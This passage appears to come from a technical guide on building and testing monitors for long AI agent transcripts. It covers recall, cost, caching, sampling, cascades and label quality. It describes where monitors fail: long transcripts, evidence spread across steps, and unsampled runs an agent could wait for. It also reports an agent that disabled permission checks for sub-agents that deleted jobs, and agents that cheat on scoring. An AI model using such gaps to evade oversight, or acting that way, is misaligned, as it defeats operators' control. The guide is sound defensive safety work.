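The resulting 4B-U model can be compared almost directly with Gemini 3 Flash because their false-positive rates are similar, at 19% and 18%. 4B-U caught 76% of the unsafe trajectories and Gemini caught 71%, a difference of about 23 trajectories, which is small enough to be due to chance. A model that operators can run on their own hardware therefore roughly matched a commercial one. This is useful, but it doesn't prove that trained monitors detect more.

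Even this comparison may favour the trained model. *ATBench* (2026) explains that the general models received AgentDoG's own prompt template, so nobody had searched for a prompt that suited them. Searching for a better prompt made a large difference for Kimi. The Shanghai laboratory also built the training data and the benchmark. On R-Judge, an older benchmark from another group, Gemini 3 Flash was right 95% of the time and the original AgentDoG 92%.

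A false-positive rate of 18% is too high for an operator who needs 1% or less, and these figures don't show which monitor would perform best at that level. The frontier models in the table are also no longer the newest, so a designer would have to repeat the comparison anyway.

Models trained to filter chat messages make poor trajectory monitors. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a safety filter for conversations, caught 40% of unsafe runs by one kind of agent and only 10% of those by a coding agent. *BraveGuard* (2026) trained such filters further on trajectories of computer-using agents. Its best reported monitor had 95.2% recall on ATBench trajectories that it hadn't trained on, and the paper's other figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly 20%. The mix of safe and unsafe runs seems to differ from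 both versions in the table, so it isn't clear how this monitor compares with AgentDoG.

A designer can get better evidence that a monitor generalises by training it on all but one benchmark, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each benchmark. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) does this with six benchmarks and a detector trained on a model's internal states. A monitor that does well only on the benchmarks it trained on has probably learned how their makers write trajectories.

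### Why short training transcripts may not help with long ones

None of the training described here gives a model practice at finding one bad step among 300, because the transcripts are too short. The average trajectory in the newer ATBench has 3,950 tokens, about as many as two steps of the example run. The median is 4,500 tokens for STRIDE transcripts and 21,800 for Gloom transcripts. Yang and colleagues left out training examples above 32,768 tokens. In the Kimi pilot, Storf and colleagues dropped test runs above 24,000 tokens, which removed 45% of the runs in one setting.

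Martin and Roger, whose experiments showed that detection falls as transcripts get longer, tried to fix this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on transcripts of 65,000 tokens. In one trial, they inserted artificial one-line attacks into real transcripts. The trained monitor became much better at finding similar commands, but showed no statistically significant gain on the subtler firewall attacks that came after harmless work. Martin and Roger suspect that the model had mainly become more sensitive to shell commands that looked out of place.

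In the other trial, they trained the monitor on generated logs with a policy to check. One log listed company spending, and the policy determined which employees needed approval for which transactions. This resembles the rule in version B and seems a sensible way to teach a model to compare distant entries. The training helped only a little with the inserted commands and made the monitor worse at catching the firewall attacks. More varied logs didn't help either. The trained monitor wasn't tested on split payments, so it might have improved on version B without improving on the firewall attacks.

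A monitor has to find evidence before it can judge it, so training it to judge better helps less when it often misses the evidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor finds the bad step in 98% of short transcripts and flags 70% of the bad steps it finds, for a recall of 69%. If training raises the flagging rate to 95%, recall rises to 93%. If the same monitor finds the bad step in only 20% of long transcripts, the same training raises recall there from 14% to just 19%. A designer who tested only on short transcripts would expect recall on long ones to rise by 24 points, when it would actually rise by 5.

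Training on short transcripts can also lead to more false alarms on long ones. AgentDoG's training data counts a trajectory as unsafe if any step is unsafe. If the trained model in effect checks each step separately, and its errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 10% over nine steps would rise to 97% over 300. A model that reads the whole transcript in one pass might not behave this way, but testing it on nine-turn trajectories can't show whether it does. Fine-tuning may also change how a model handles length, and Xu found that short-session scores didn't predict which monitors would fail on long sessions.

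The simplest response is to use a trained monitor only on inputs of the length it was trained on. A model trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens could read the example run in chunks of about 15 steps and use what it learned about version A, but it would still need a ledger or summaries for version B.

The alternative is to train on long transcripts. The designer could put the same attack at many positions in harmless work, and include the same work without the attack so that the model doesn't learn to treat length as a sign of guilt. Each attack should fit the task around it, or the model may again learn to look for out-of-place commands. Martin and Roger's trials stopped at 65,000 tokens, about a ninth of the example run, so they can't show whether training at full length would work.

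## Token cost, delay and how to spend a fixed budget

Any monitor that covers the whole example run has to read all 600,000 tokens at least once. How many more tokens it uses depends mainly on how often it rereads the same steps and how many calls it makes, because every call repeats the instructions (1,500 tokens per call in the table).

| Design | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript once | 1 | 601,500 |
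| 15 independent chunks | 15 | 622,500 |
| 15 chunks with a 1,000-token running summary | 15 | about 637,000 |
| 15 separate 1,000-token summaries and a final call | 16 | 639,000 |
| Each step alone | 300 | 1.05 million |
| Full prefix every 20 steps | 15 | 4.8 million |
| Full prefix at every step | 300 | about 91 million |

The first four designs are within about 6% of each other in input cost, so it is a poor reason to choose between them. Reading each step alone costs more because the instructions are almost as long as the step.

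Rereading the prefix is expensive because the cost grows with the square of the run's length. Suppose a run has N steps of t tokens each and the monitor reads the prefix every s steps. The first call reads s steps, the second 2s, and so on up to N. Leaving out the instructions, the total is

t · (s + 2s + … + N) = tN² / (2s) + tN / 2

The first term dominates for long runs. If the example run doubled to 600 steps, reading the prefix every 20 steps would take 18.6 million tokens, almost four times as many as before, while the chunked designs would use only twice as many. The designer can avoid this quadratic growth by fixing the number of checks instead of the gap between them. Fifteen evenly spaced checks always add up to eight readings of the full transcript, but the gaps get wider as runs get longer.

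### The bill at list prices

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Reasoning counts as output, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict cost as much as 5,000 tokens of input.

Prompt caching lowers the cost of rereading. The provider stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and charges less for that part when a later call begins with exactly the same text. With Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.10, a twentieth of the normal input price.

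The next table assumes 1,000 output tokens for each verdict and 1,000 for each summary. The last column assumes that every possible reuse of earlier text succeeds.

| Design | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript once | $1.21 | $1.21 |
| 15 independent chunks | $1.40 | $1.36 |
| Separate summaries and a final call | $1.44 | $1.40 |
| Running summary | $1.57 | $1.53 |
| Each step alone | $5.10 | $4.25 |
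| Full prefix every 20 steps | $9.80 | $2.08 |
| Full prefix at every step | $184.50 | $13.52 |

With caching, reviewing the whole transcript so far every 20 steps is cheaper than judging each step on its own. Caching hardly changes the cost of designs that read each step only once. Most of the cost of judging each step on its own comes from output tokens, which cost $3.00 for 300 verdicts.

Extra reasoning therefore adds little cost when the monitor makes few calls, as it does in a single pass or with a few large chunks. If each verdict took 5,000 output tokens instead of 1,000, the single pass would cost $0.04 more, while judging each step separately would cost $12 more.

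The savings from caching depend on the time between calls. If the agent takes 30 seconds per step, the 20 steps between checks take ten minutes, and text stored for five minutes expires before the next check. The developer then pays the storage price for the whole prefix on every call, and the total rises to about $12.20, more than without caching. Storing the text for an hour costs $4 per million tokens and brings the total to about $2.98. A monitor that reads a finished transcript can make its calls in quick succession and use the cheaper five-minute storage.

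Caching also requires the earlier text to stay identical. Observation masking changes the middle of the prompt whenever a placeholder replaces another old tool result, and the provider can't reuse anything after the first change. If the designer wants both masking and caching, it is simpler to mask every tool result from the start.

For work that isn't urgent, Anthropic's batch service halves the price of input and output. A single pass then costs about $0.61, and 15 independent chunks cost about $0.70. The batch service works poorly for a running summary because the operator can't submit the second chunk until the first summary comes back.

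The price per token can also depend on chunk length. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. For longer prompts, the whole prompt is charged at $0.50 per million. Fifteen chunks of 20 steps therefore cost $0.06 in input, while five chunks of 60 steps cost $0.30. With this model, 100,000 tokens is a sensible upper limit for a chunk, even if the model can reliably read longer ones.

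### Which calls have to wait

Once a run has finished, the monitor can read all the independent chunks at the same time. If each call takes 20 seconds, 15 chunks take about 20 seconds. Separate summaries take about 40, because the final call has to wait for them. A running summary takes five minutes, because each call uses the summary from the one before. The monitor can also read all 15 prefixes at once, but then no call can reuse text stored by an earlier one, so the price goes back up to $9.80.

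A running summary does not have this disadvantage while the agent is still working. If the agent takes ten minutes to produce each chunk, a 20-second call on one chunk can finish well before the next is ready.

It matters much more whether the agent has to wait for the monitor. Offline monitoring, GovAI's term for review after the fact, doesn't slow the agent down. Blocking monitoring, or gating, makes the agent wait for each check, so at three seconds per check, blocking all 300 steps adds 15 minutes to the run.

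Offline review is good enough when the operator can undo the damage. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic relies on it mainly for actions whose consequences can be reversed, or whose harm is small compared with the benefit of learning about the misbehaviour. The company in version B might get its $12,000 back from the supplier, but nobody can recall the customer data that leaves in version A.

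Periodic checks of the transcript so far fall between offline and blocking monitoring, and they are usually too infrequent to stop an attack. Pramod and colleagues counted the messages between an agent's first commitment to a harmful goal and its carrying out that goal. The median was 10 messages when a user had split up a harmful request and 2 in prompt-injection attacks. Checking every 20 steps means checking about every 40 messages, because each step has an action and a result. If an attack starts at a random point between checks, a check falls within a 10-message window 25% of the time and within a 2-message window 5% of the time.

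A designer who wants to prevent fast attacks has to check actions before they run, but not necessarily all of them. If 30 of the 300 steps are uploads, payments, deletions or changes to permissions, checking only those adds 90 seconds to the run. These checks cost about $0.51 with Sonnet 5.5 if each call reads one step.

The monitor needs to read more than a single step to stop the last payment in version B, but it can do the slow reading beforehand, extracting payments from each finished chunk into the ledger while the agent continues. At step 240, the blocking call then reads the ledger, the proposed payment and the few steps since the last finished chunk, so the agent waits for one short call instead of a reading of 480,000 tokens.

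Blocking also changes which errors are acceptable. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a miss lets a violation go ahead, while a false alarm sends a legitimate call to a person, and people who see too many false alarms start approving calls without looking. They therefore recommend two configurations. The first keeps recall high at low cost, and the second raises recall as far as possible before precision drops sharply. The second makes more sense for a few irreversible actions than for every file the agent opens.

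### Reviewing a sample of stopping points

An operator can save money by running the monitor only at randomly chosen steps and having it read the transcript up to that point. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such a system for the coding agents its staff use. For more than 90% of employees, at least 10% of code edits and shell commands trigger a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.5. Each time, the monitor judges the latest action and all earlier ones in the transcript, so it covers many more than 10% of actions.

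The coverage is easy to estimate if every step triggers a review independently with probability q. Step i appears in the review at step i and in any later one, which gives it N − i + 1 chances. The probability that the monitor reads it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^(N − i + 1)

| Share of steps that trigger a review | Step 140 read | Step 240 read | Step 291 read | Step 300 read | Average input tokens |
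|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% | 25% | 22.7 million |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 65% | 10% | 9.1 million |
| 0.2% | 28% | 11% | 2% | 0.2% | 180,000 |

At a 10% rate, the upload in version A is almost certain to be read, and the next review comes nine steps later on average. An attack in the last step, however, has only one chance of being read. Adding one reading of the finished transcript ensures that the last step is covered, and it uses 601,500 tokens, a small addition to the 9.1 million that reviews at this rate already use. More frequent reviews tend to catch more, but the 25% rate uses about 38 times as many input tokens as a single reading.

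By April 2026, Anthropic was sampling 25% of the calls that contained tool actions in its most common agent set-ups. That was enough to cover most prompts, since most transcripts contain many actions. It sampled 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. If each call in a 300-call run has a 0.2% chance of being sampled, the monitor has a 55% chance of missing the whole run.

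*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, gives the same sampling rates and adds that the monitor reads roughly half of the tokens from common agent set-ups at some point. The blogger says the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

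Coverage limits recall. If the monitor reads half of all trajectories and catches 90% of the bad ones it reads, overall recall is 45%, assuming attacks are equally common in the unread half. Anthropic thinks gaps in its coverage work roughly like a fixed loss of recall, because its models probably wouldn't exploit the gaps competently without being told about them. An agent that knew which runs go unread could wait for one of those runs before attacking.

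Some runs never reach the monitor, whatever the sampling rate. The August account describes an employee's agent that started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Offline monitoring covered neither the agent nor its sub-agents. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Checking that every run reaches the monitor may therefore be a better first use of money than sampling more of the runs that already do.

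### A cheap monitor in front of a costly one

If the cheap first monitor in a cascade costs c₁ per trajectory, the costly second one costs c₂, and the first flags a share f of trajectories, the average cost is

c₁ + f · c₂

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 20 and f = 5%, the average cost is 2 units instead of 20. The 20-to-1 ratio is exactly the price ratio between Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, for both input and output, on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Reading the example run in 15 chunks costs about $0.07 with Haiku and $1.40 with Sonnet, so the cascade would average $0.14. For 100,000 such runs, that is about $14,000 instead of $140,000.

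If the first monitor catches 95% of bad runs and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Nobody seems to have tested whether Haiku 5.5 can catch 95% of bad runs while flagging only 5% of all runs, so the savings are uncertain until the designer measures this.

Shared misses harm a cascade's recall less than an ensemble's. In a cascade, the second monitor reads only the runs that the first flags. Suppose the second would catch 90% of bad runs if it read every run, and the first misses 5%. If the second would also have missed that 5%, the cascade still catches 90%. If the two monitors never miss the same run, the cascade catches 85%. In an ensemble where any alarm counts, a second monitor improves recall only by catching bad runs that the first misses.

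A cascade can't catch anything that the first monitor clears. If the first monitor reads chunks independently, version B never reaches the second monitor, however capable that one is. The first monitor therefore needs a view that includes every kind of evidence the operator cares about, even if its judgement is crude.

Most trajectories are harmless, so they almost entirely determine what share gets flagged. In *StepShield*, fixed rules decided 74.2% of steps at no cost and sent the rest to a language model that cost $0.0003 per step. When the proportion of misbehaving runs rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. The operator can therefore estimate the cost from ordinary traffic before any misbehaviour occurs.

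Those savings hold only if the second monitor judges steps individually. If each step has a 25% chance of being flagged, practically every 300-step transcript contains a flagged step. If one flag sent the whole transcript to the second monitor, that monitor would read nearly everything and the cascade would save nothing. When the second monitor reads whole transcripts, the designer should set the first monitor's threshold per transcript, not per step.

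The two stages can also use the same model but show it different parts of the transcript. In Anthropic's April system, an Opus 4.6 monitor first read only the agent's replies, including its reasoning, and covered every reply from the most common agent set-ups. It flagged 1.2% of monitored traffic, and a second Opus 4.6 monitor then read the flagged replies with the prompts that led to them. Each reply is short, so the first stage costs little even with an expensive model. The first stage would probably catch an agent that writes about its plan, but the sampled reviews have to catch one that reveals nothing in its replies.

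### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the operator can spend an average of 2 units per run. If the expensive monitor reads a random 10% of runs and has 90% recall on those, it catches 9% of all bad runs. The cascade costs the same and catches 85.5%, because the expensive monitor reads the runs that the cheap monitor rates most suspicious.

For a budget of B units, the share of trajectories that the second monitor can read is

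f = (B − c₁) / c₂

The operator ranks trajectories by the first monitor's score and sends the top fraction f to the second monitor. With a budget of 1.5 units, f is 2.5%, and with 3 units it is 10%. The first monitor should therefore be the one with the highest recall when it flags that share of trajectories, rather than the one with the best AUC.

Each additional unit of budget should go where it catches the most additional bad runs. Suppose raising f from 5% to 10% increases the first monitor's recall from 95% to 97%. Overall recall then rises from 85.5% to 87.3%, so one unit buys 1.8 points. For about the same money, Haiku could fill in a ledger from every chunk. If half of the bad runs were split payments that the chunk monitor always missed, the ledger would add far more than 1.8 points, as long as the second monitor also received it. When the first monitor misses bad runs because its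 input lacks the necessary information, spending on a different input is usually better than loosening its threshold.

The operator's budget also has to cover human reviewers. If a reviewer costs $80 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each alarm, an alarm costs $20, about as much as 16 single-pass readings by Sonnet 5.5. If 1% of trajectories reach a reviewer, review costs $0.20 per trajectory, more than the $0.14 for the cascade's tokens, so reducing false alarms saves more than reducing token costs.

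This may explain why Anthropic's February system put the more expensive model first. The Opus 4.5 monitor produced about 10,000 alarms a week. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, a full working week for more than 60 people. A cheaper model, Sonnet 4.5, removed common kinds of false alarm and summarised the remaining alarms. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

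The filter saves reviewers' time but lowers recall. In the April version, the second stage discarded 95% of the alarms from the monitor that read prompts and replies. When Anthropic inserted five attack transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, four were still flagged after the final stage. With only five cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The first stage also flagged two real incidents in which an agent had accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because the second stage focused on more dangerous behaviour.

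## Testing a design before relying on it

Whether a cascade saves money depends on how much misbehaviour its cheap first monitor catches, and the operator has to measure that. Published figures for other designs are a poor substitute, because they mostly come from different agents, shorter transcripts and older monitor models. A test that avoids these problems has five steps:

1. Collect harmless transcripts of the agent's own work, including some as long as the longest in use. Make bad ones by adding misbehaviour to copies, and keep the originals.
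2. Divide the material by task into three parts, one for developing the designs, one for setting thresholds and one for the final test.
3. Fix each design, then set its threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless transcripts.
4. Measure recall on the final part, separately for each transcript length, for each position of the bad act, and for local and spread evidence.
5. Compare designs at equal cost.

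### Building the transcripts and splitting them

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a good way to make the bad transcripts. Its benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 runs in which a research agent cheats on its task's scoring. For 128 of them, GLM-5.2 inserted the cheating commands into a real run and then edited any later output that those commands would have changed. Without those edits, a file the agent had supposedly overwritten might reappear unchanged, and a monitor could notice the contradiction instead of the cheating.

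HackBench is unusually close to real use. Its median run has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack, and over a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens. By contrast, the 517 trajectories in TRACE, the dataset from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), have between 14 and 49 messages each. The best monitor on HackBench, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands in an average run. Because every HackBench run contains a hack, a designer can't use it to set a threshold and needs harmless transcripts for that.

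Training and test data should be split by task or source, because transcripts from the same source share patterns that a monitor can learn. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to detect reward hacking. It reached an AUC of 0.997 on new transcripts from the six sources it had trained on. When they left one source out of training and tested on it, the AUC averaged 0.895, not far above the 0.859 it had before fine-tuning. A harmless transcript and its altered copy must also stay on the same side of the split.

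Setting each model's threshold separately matters just as much. Quan and colleagues ran six models without training them and counted any score above 50 out of 100 as an alarm. At that cutoff, the false-positive rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, so comparing their recall there would mostly measure how readily each model raises an alarm.

A monitor can have high overall recall and still miss most attacks in long transcripts. If it catches 90% of attacks in short transcripts and 30% in long ones, and 80% of the attacks in the test set are in short transcripts, its overall recall is 78%. The designer could measure recall separately at 50,000, 150,000, 300,000 and 600,000 tokens, with the bad act near the start, in the middle and near the end. When the evidence is spread over several payments, as in version B, it has no single position, so the test should vary the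 distance between the first payment and the last.

Designs should also be compared at equal cost. At the prices in the previous section, judging every step separately costs $4.25 for the example run, which would pay for three readings in chunks. If the stepwise monitor outperforms one chunked reading, the designer should check whether it also outperforms three.

### How many harmless transcripts the test needs

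Suppose a monitor raises no alarms on n harmless transcripts. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 300 transcripts and no false alarms, the designer can claim only that the rate is below about 1%. A claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at about 3.7/n, which is why the 293 harmless MALT transcripts allowed a rate of up to 1.3%.)

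A few false alarms don't ruin the test, but they make it longer:

| False alarms seen | Transcripts needed for "below 1%" | Transcripts needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

These numbers hold only if the transcripts are independent. If the 300 transcripts are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent transcripts. The upper bound is then 5.5%. Adding tasks lowers the bound much more than adding attempts at the same tasks.

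Schirmer and colleagues' threshold method guarantees its limit only on average, so a single threshold can exceed it. By the same bound, a designer who uses 99 harmless transcripts, the minimum for a 1% limit, could get a threshold with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3%.

Running the monitor costs far less than having people check all the transcripts first. A single pass over 3,000 transcripts of 600,000 tokens each would cost about $1,800 through Anthropic's batch service. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of invented information in industrial agents' runs, reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory. At that pace, 3,000 trajectories would take 400 to 600 hours, and transcripts of 600,000 tokens would take much longer.

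If one run in 10,000 is bad, 3,000 runs drawn at random from ordinary traffic contain 0.3 bad ones on average. The designer can therefore provisionally treat all 3,000 as harmless and have people read only the ones the monitor flags.

### Comparing two designs on the same transcripts

Measuring recall takes fewer transcripts because it doesn't need to be known to a tenth of a percent. If a monitor catches 70% of 50 bad transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is about 13 percentage points either way. With 200 transcripts, it is about 6 points. These sample sizes apply to each length or position reported separately, so a full breakdown soon requires over a thousand transcripts.

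When the question is which of two designs is better, the designer can get more from the same transcripts by running both designs on all of them. Here is a made-up result for 200 bad transcripts:

| | Design Q catches it | Design Q misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Design P catches it | 134 | 6 |
| Design P misses it | 22 | 38 |

P has a recall of 70% and Q has 78%. If these figures came from two different sets of 200 transcripts, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 17 points, and the designer couldn't be sure that Q was better at all. But 172 of the transcripts gave both designs the same result and so can't favour either one. With b = 6 caught only by P and c = 22 caught only by Q, the standard error of the difference is

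SE = (1/n) · √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)

This comes to 2.6 points, and the interval narrows to between 3 and 13 points. If the designs were equally good, each of the 28 disputed transcripts would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would happen about 0.4% of the time.

Testing two designs on the same transcripts can reveal even a small difference clearly if the designs usually agree, as two variants of one prompt will. *hacktrace* (2026), which tests detectors of reward hacking in generated code, reports an interval for the difference between two scores. This is more informative than two separate intervals that might overlap. Its two best detectors on one target scored 0.990 and 0.969, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.010 to 0.036.

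### Ways a test can flatter a monitor

Few designers have enough 600,000-token transcripts of agents misbehaving, so they lengthen short ones, and the padding may look different from the original. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang and colleagues measured the similarity between the original sequence of actions and the lengthened one. For the misspelt payment address, it was 0.85 in the shortest group and 0.43 in the longest. Any added step lowers this figure, so a low value doesn't prove that a monitor could spot the padding. A more direct check is to pad some harmless transcripts and ask a model to find where the padding was added. If it can, the monitor may be treating the original stretch differently from the padding, and its recall on real long runs could be better or worse than the test suggests. Inserting the attack into a run that was already long avoids the problem.

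Harmless transcripts can be too easy. A monitor that flags every upload will look excellent if none of them contain uploads. The harmless set needs approved uploads, security work and large payments made with a manager's consent. For version B, in a matching harmless transcript, the agent pays the same three amounts to the same supplier, but for three separate invoices. Storf and colleagues could also tell their harmless agents to act clumsily or make accidental errors, so that a monitor had to distinguish incompetence from scheming.

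Some features that give away the label are harder to notice. In part of the *hacktrace* data, most runs that took a shortcut passed the visible tests, while most honest runs failed them. A detector could do well there just by checking whether the tests passed. *hacktrace* therefore also reports results for the passing runs alone. A designer can do the same for any feature that correlates with the label, by testing the monitor on runs that share that feature.

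A designer who builds a payment ledger to catch split payments learns little by testing it on split payments. Someone else should write some of the attacks after the design is fixed, and at least one kind of misbehaviour in the test should be missing from the development data. When Quan and colleagues left School of Reward Hacks out of their training data, fine-tuning on the other five sources lowered the AUC on it from 0.869 to 0.729, even though the average across sources rose.

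**Prompted misbehaviour.** Almost all the bad transcripts in monitoring research come from agents that were told to misbehave, or from inserting misbehaviour into transcripts, because spontaneous cases are scarce. Li and colleagues found that their agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and then only in a few ways, which is why just 41 of their 169 runs are natural. Yang and colleagues, who built AutoMonitor-Bench, give another reason for prompting. When an agent fails without prompting, people often can't tell whether it exploited a loophole or wasn't good enough, so they kept only tasks with a clear bad answer and a clear harmless one.

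That makes the labels reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real monitoring, where doubtful cases are a large part of the work. A designer should report recall on natural cases separately, even if there are few. With 41 cases and 70% recall, the 95% confidence interval is about 14 points either way, but a drop from 90% on prompted cases to 50% on natural ones would still be obvious.

### How far to trust the labels

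A labelling model can miss the same things the monitor misses, and human review doesn't always fix this. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol screen transcripts to find candidates for their natural set, and people then checked what it found. Nobody reviewed the hacks that the screen missed, so the set probably overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol and similar monitors perform.

Several benchmarks have had people check a sample of their labels. An outside annotator judged 305 *hacktrace* runs without seeing the existing labels and agreed with 97.0% of them. *TrajAD* (2026) planted errors in agent runs, and reviewers agreed with 96.2% of 500 labels and 94.5% of the stated error locations. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), people made the original labels. After a first filter, three annotators labelled each remaining step of 558 computer-use runs, and their agreement was also high (a kappa of 0.84,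 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

People agree less when the question calls for more judgement. Three graduate students labelled how the agent had failed in 50 unsafe trajectories from *ATBench*, and they matched the official label only 60% to 72% of the time. Annotators for *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents notice and respond to risk, were unanimous on 165 of 243 items and tied on 11. For *PreAct-Bench*, people agreed with GPT-5-mini's labels more than they agreed with each other. *PreAct-Bench* presents this as support for the labels, but it also means that the human judgements were an unreliable standard.

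Human labels can be wrong too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that human annotators for another benchmark had marked as successful, and judged that 8 had failed. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 46%, and the labels concern task success rather than misconduct. Still, labels with an error rate near the bottom of that range couldn't support a claim about a 1% false-positive rate.

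An estimated 6% of the unchecked MALT runs are mislabeled as harmless. A monitor that caught 80% of these hidden bad runs and never raised a false alarm would still appear to have a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Raising the threshold to bring that rate down to 1% would make the monitor miss more real misconduct. This is the best argument for having people read every alarm on the harmless set before counting it as false.

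Having a program assign labels avoids disputes over them, but the rule it applies still matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counted a SHADE-Arena run as harmless if the agent finished its main task and didn't complete the malicious side task. Under that rule, a run in which the agent finished its main task but tried and failed to leak data would be labeled harmless, and a monitor that flagged the attempt would be scored as raising a false alarm. Failed attempts are better treated as a third group, with recall reported separately. The study also excluded one pair of tasks because an agent could complete the side task through incompetence.

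### Signs that a design is failing

The breakdown of results often points to the cause of a problem:

| Sign | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recall falls when the bad act is in the middle | The transcript is longer than the monitor can read reliably | Cut the transcript just after the act and run the monitor again |
| Harmless transcripts score higher as they get longer | More chunks give more chances of a high score, or the padding looks odd | Compare padded transcripts with real ones of the same length |
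| The worst transcripts get low scores | The monitor refused to answer and the software recorded a low score | Count refusals separately on bad and harmless transcripts |
| The monitor raises an alarm but can't name a step | It is reacting to the topic or tone of the run | Ask for a step number and a quotation, then remove that step and score the run again |
| The monitor misses spread evidence that it catches in a short version | A summary or ledger left out the decisive fact | Add the fact to the final call by hand |

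Refusals can make a monitor's recall look too low or too high, depending on how they are handled. If a monitor refuses to judge 30 of 100 bad transcripts and the software records the lowest score for them, recall can't exceed 70%. If the designer drops those transcripts instead, recall on the other 70 might be 95%. Quan and colleagues compared several input formats using only the examples that the model had scored successfully in every format. That was harmless because it excluded only 33 of 5,021 examples, but it would be a serious mistake with the monitor that refused nearly every transcript with split payments.

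For the last row, the designer can also keep the judge and replace the model that extracts the evidence. Quan and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 Flash judge quotations from each transcript. Its AUC was 0.958 when it chose the quotations itself and 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose them. The judge was the same both times, so the drop came from the change of extractor, and upgrading the judge would have been the wrong fix.

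### Checks after deployment

The operator can keep measuring recall by planting bad transcripts in the live queue. These transcripts should go through every filter and reach reviewers who don't know which ones are planted. If the system catches all of 60 planted transcripts, its miss rate is probably below 5%, by the same bound as earlier. Planting 60 takes 12 weeks at five a week. The planted attacks need to change over time, or the staff will end up tuning the monitor to them.

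Planted cases only cover misbehaviour that somebody has thought of, so people should also review a random sample of unflagged runs. However, a small sample is unlikely to catch rare misbehaviour. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs with 10 bad ones, the 2 that the monitor misses are among about 99,000 unflagged runs, and a random sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including either. If all 300 are harmless, the operator has shown only that fewer than 1% of unflagged runs are bad, so there could still be almost 1,000 bad ones.

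Most of the reviewers' time is better spent on the runs that scored just below the threshold. If one of the two missed runs is among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs, reviewing 200 of those has a 20% chance of finding it, compared with 0.2% for 200 drawn from all the unflagged runs. Some of the sample should still be fully random, because a monitor that fails to recognise a kind of misbehaviour will give it a low score.

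Reviewers also need a procedure. *Think Fast* (2026) describes the one used for SHADE-Arena, in which three people scored each transcript independently. Each read the user's request, took notes while reading the run, summarised it and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 100. That isn't practical for the example run, where the agent's text and commands alone would take about five hours to read. For runs that long, reviewers will probably have to start from a list of payments, uploads, deletions and permission changes and read the parts of the transcript around each one.

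Counting alarms is an easy way to detect change. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate should raise about 100 alarms on 10,000 harmless runs, and usually between 80 and 120 if the runs are independent. If a week with that many runs produces 150 alarms, or only 40, something has changed.

The change will often be a new agent model. It may take more steps, use different tools or explain itself differently, so the operator should use harmless runs by the new agent to reset the threshold and insert the old attacks into those runs. If the monitor model changes, the operator should repeat the whole test, including the longest transcripts. Running the old and new monitors on the same transcripts allows a paired comparison, but each time the operator uses those transcripts to make a choice, they become a little more like development data, and some fresh cases should be added.

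Operators don't always choose when to switch models. Quan and colleagues couldn't finish testing Grok 4.1 Fast because the provider withdrew it partway through. An operator who depends on a commercial model should have a second one already tested, with its own threshold, in case the first is withdrawn.
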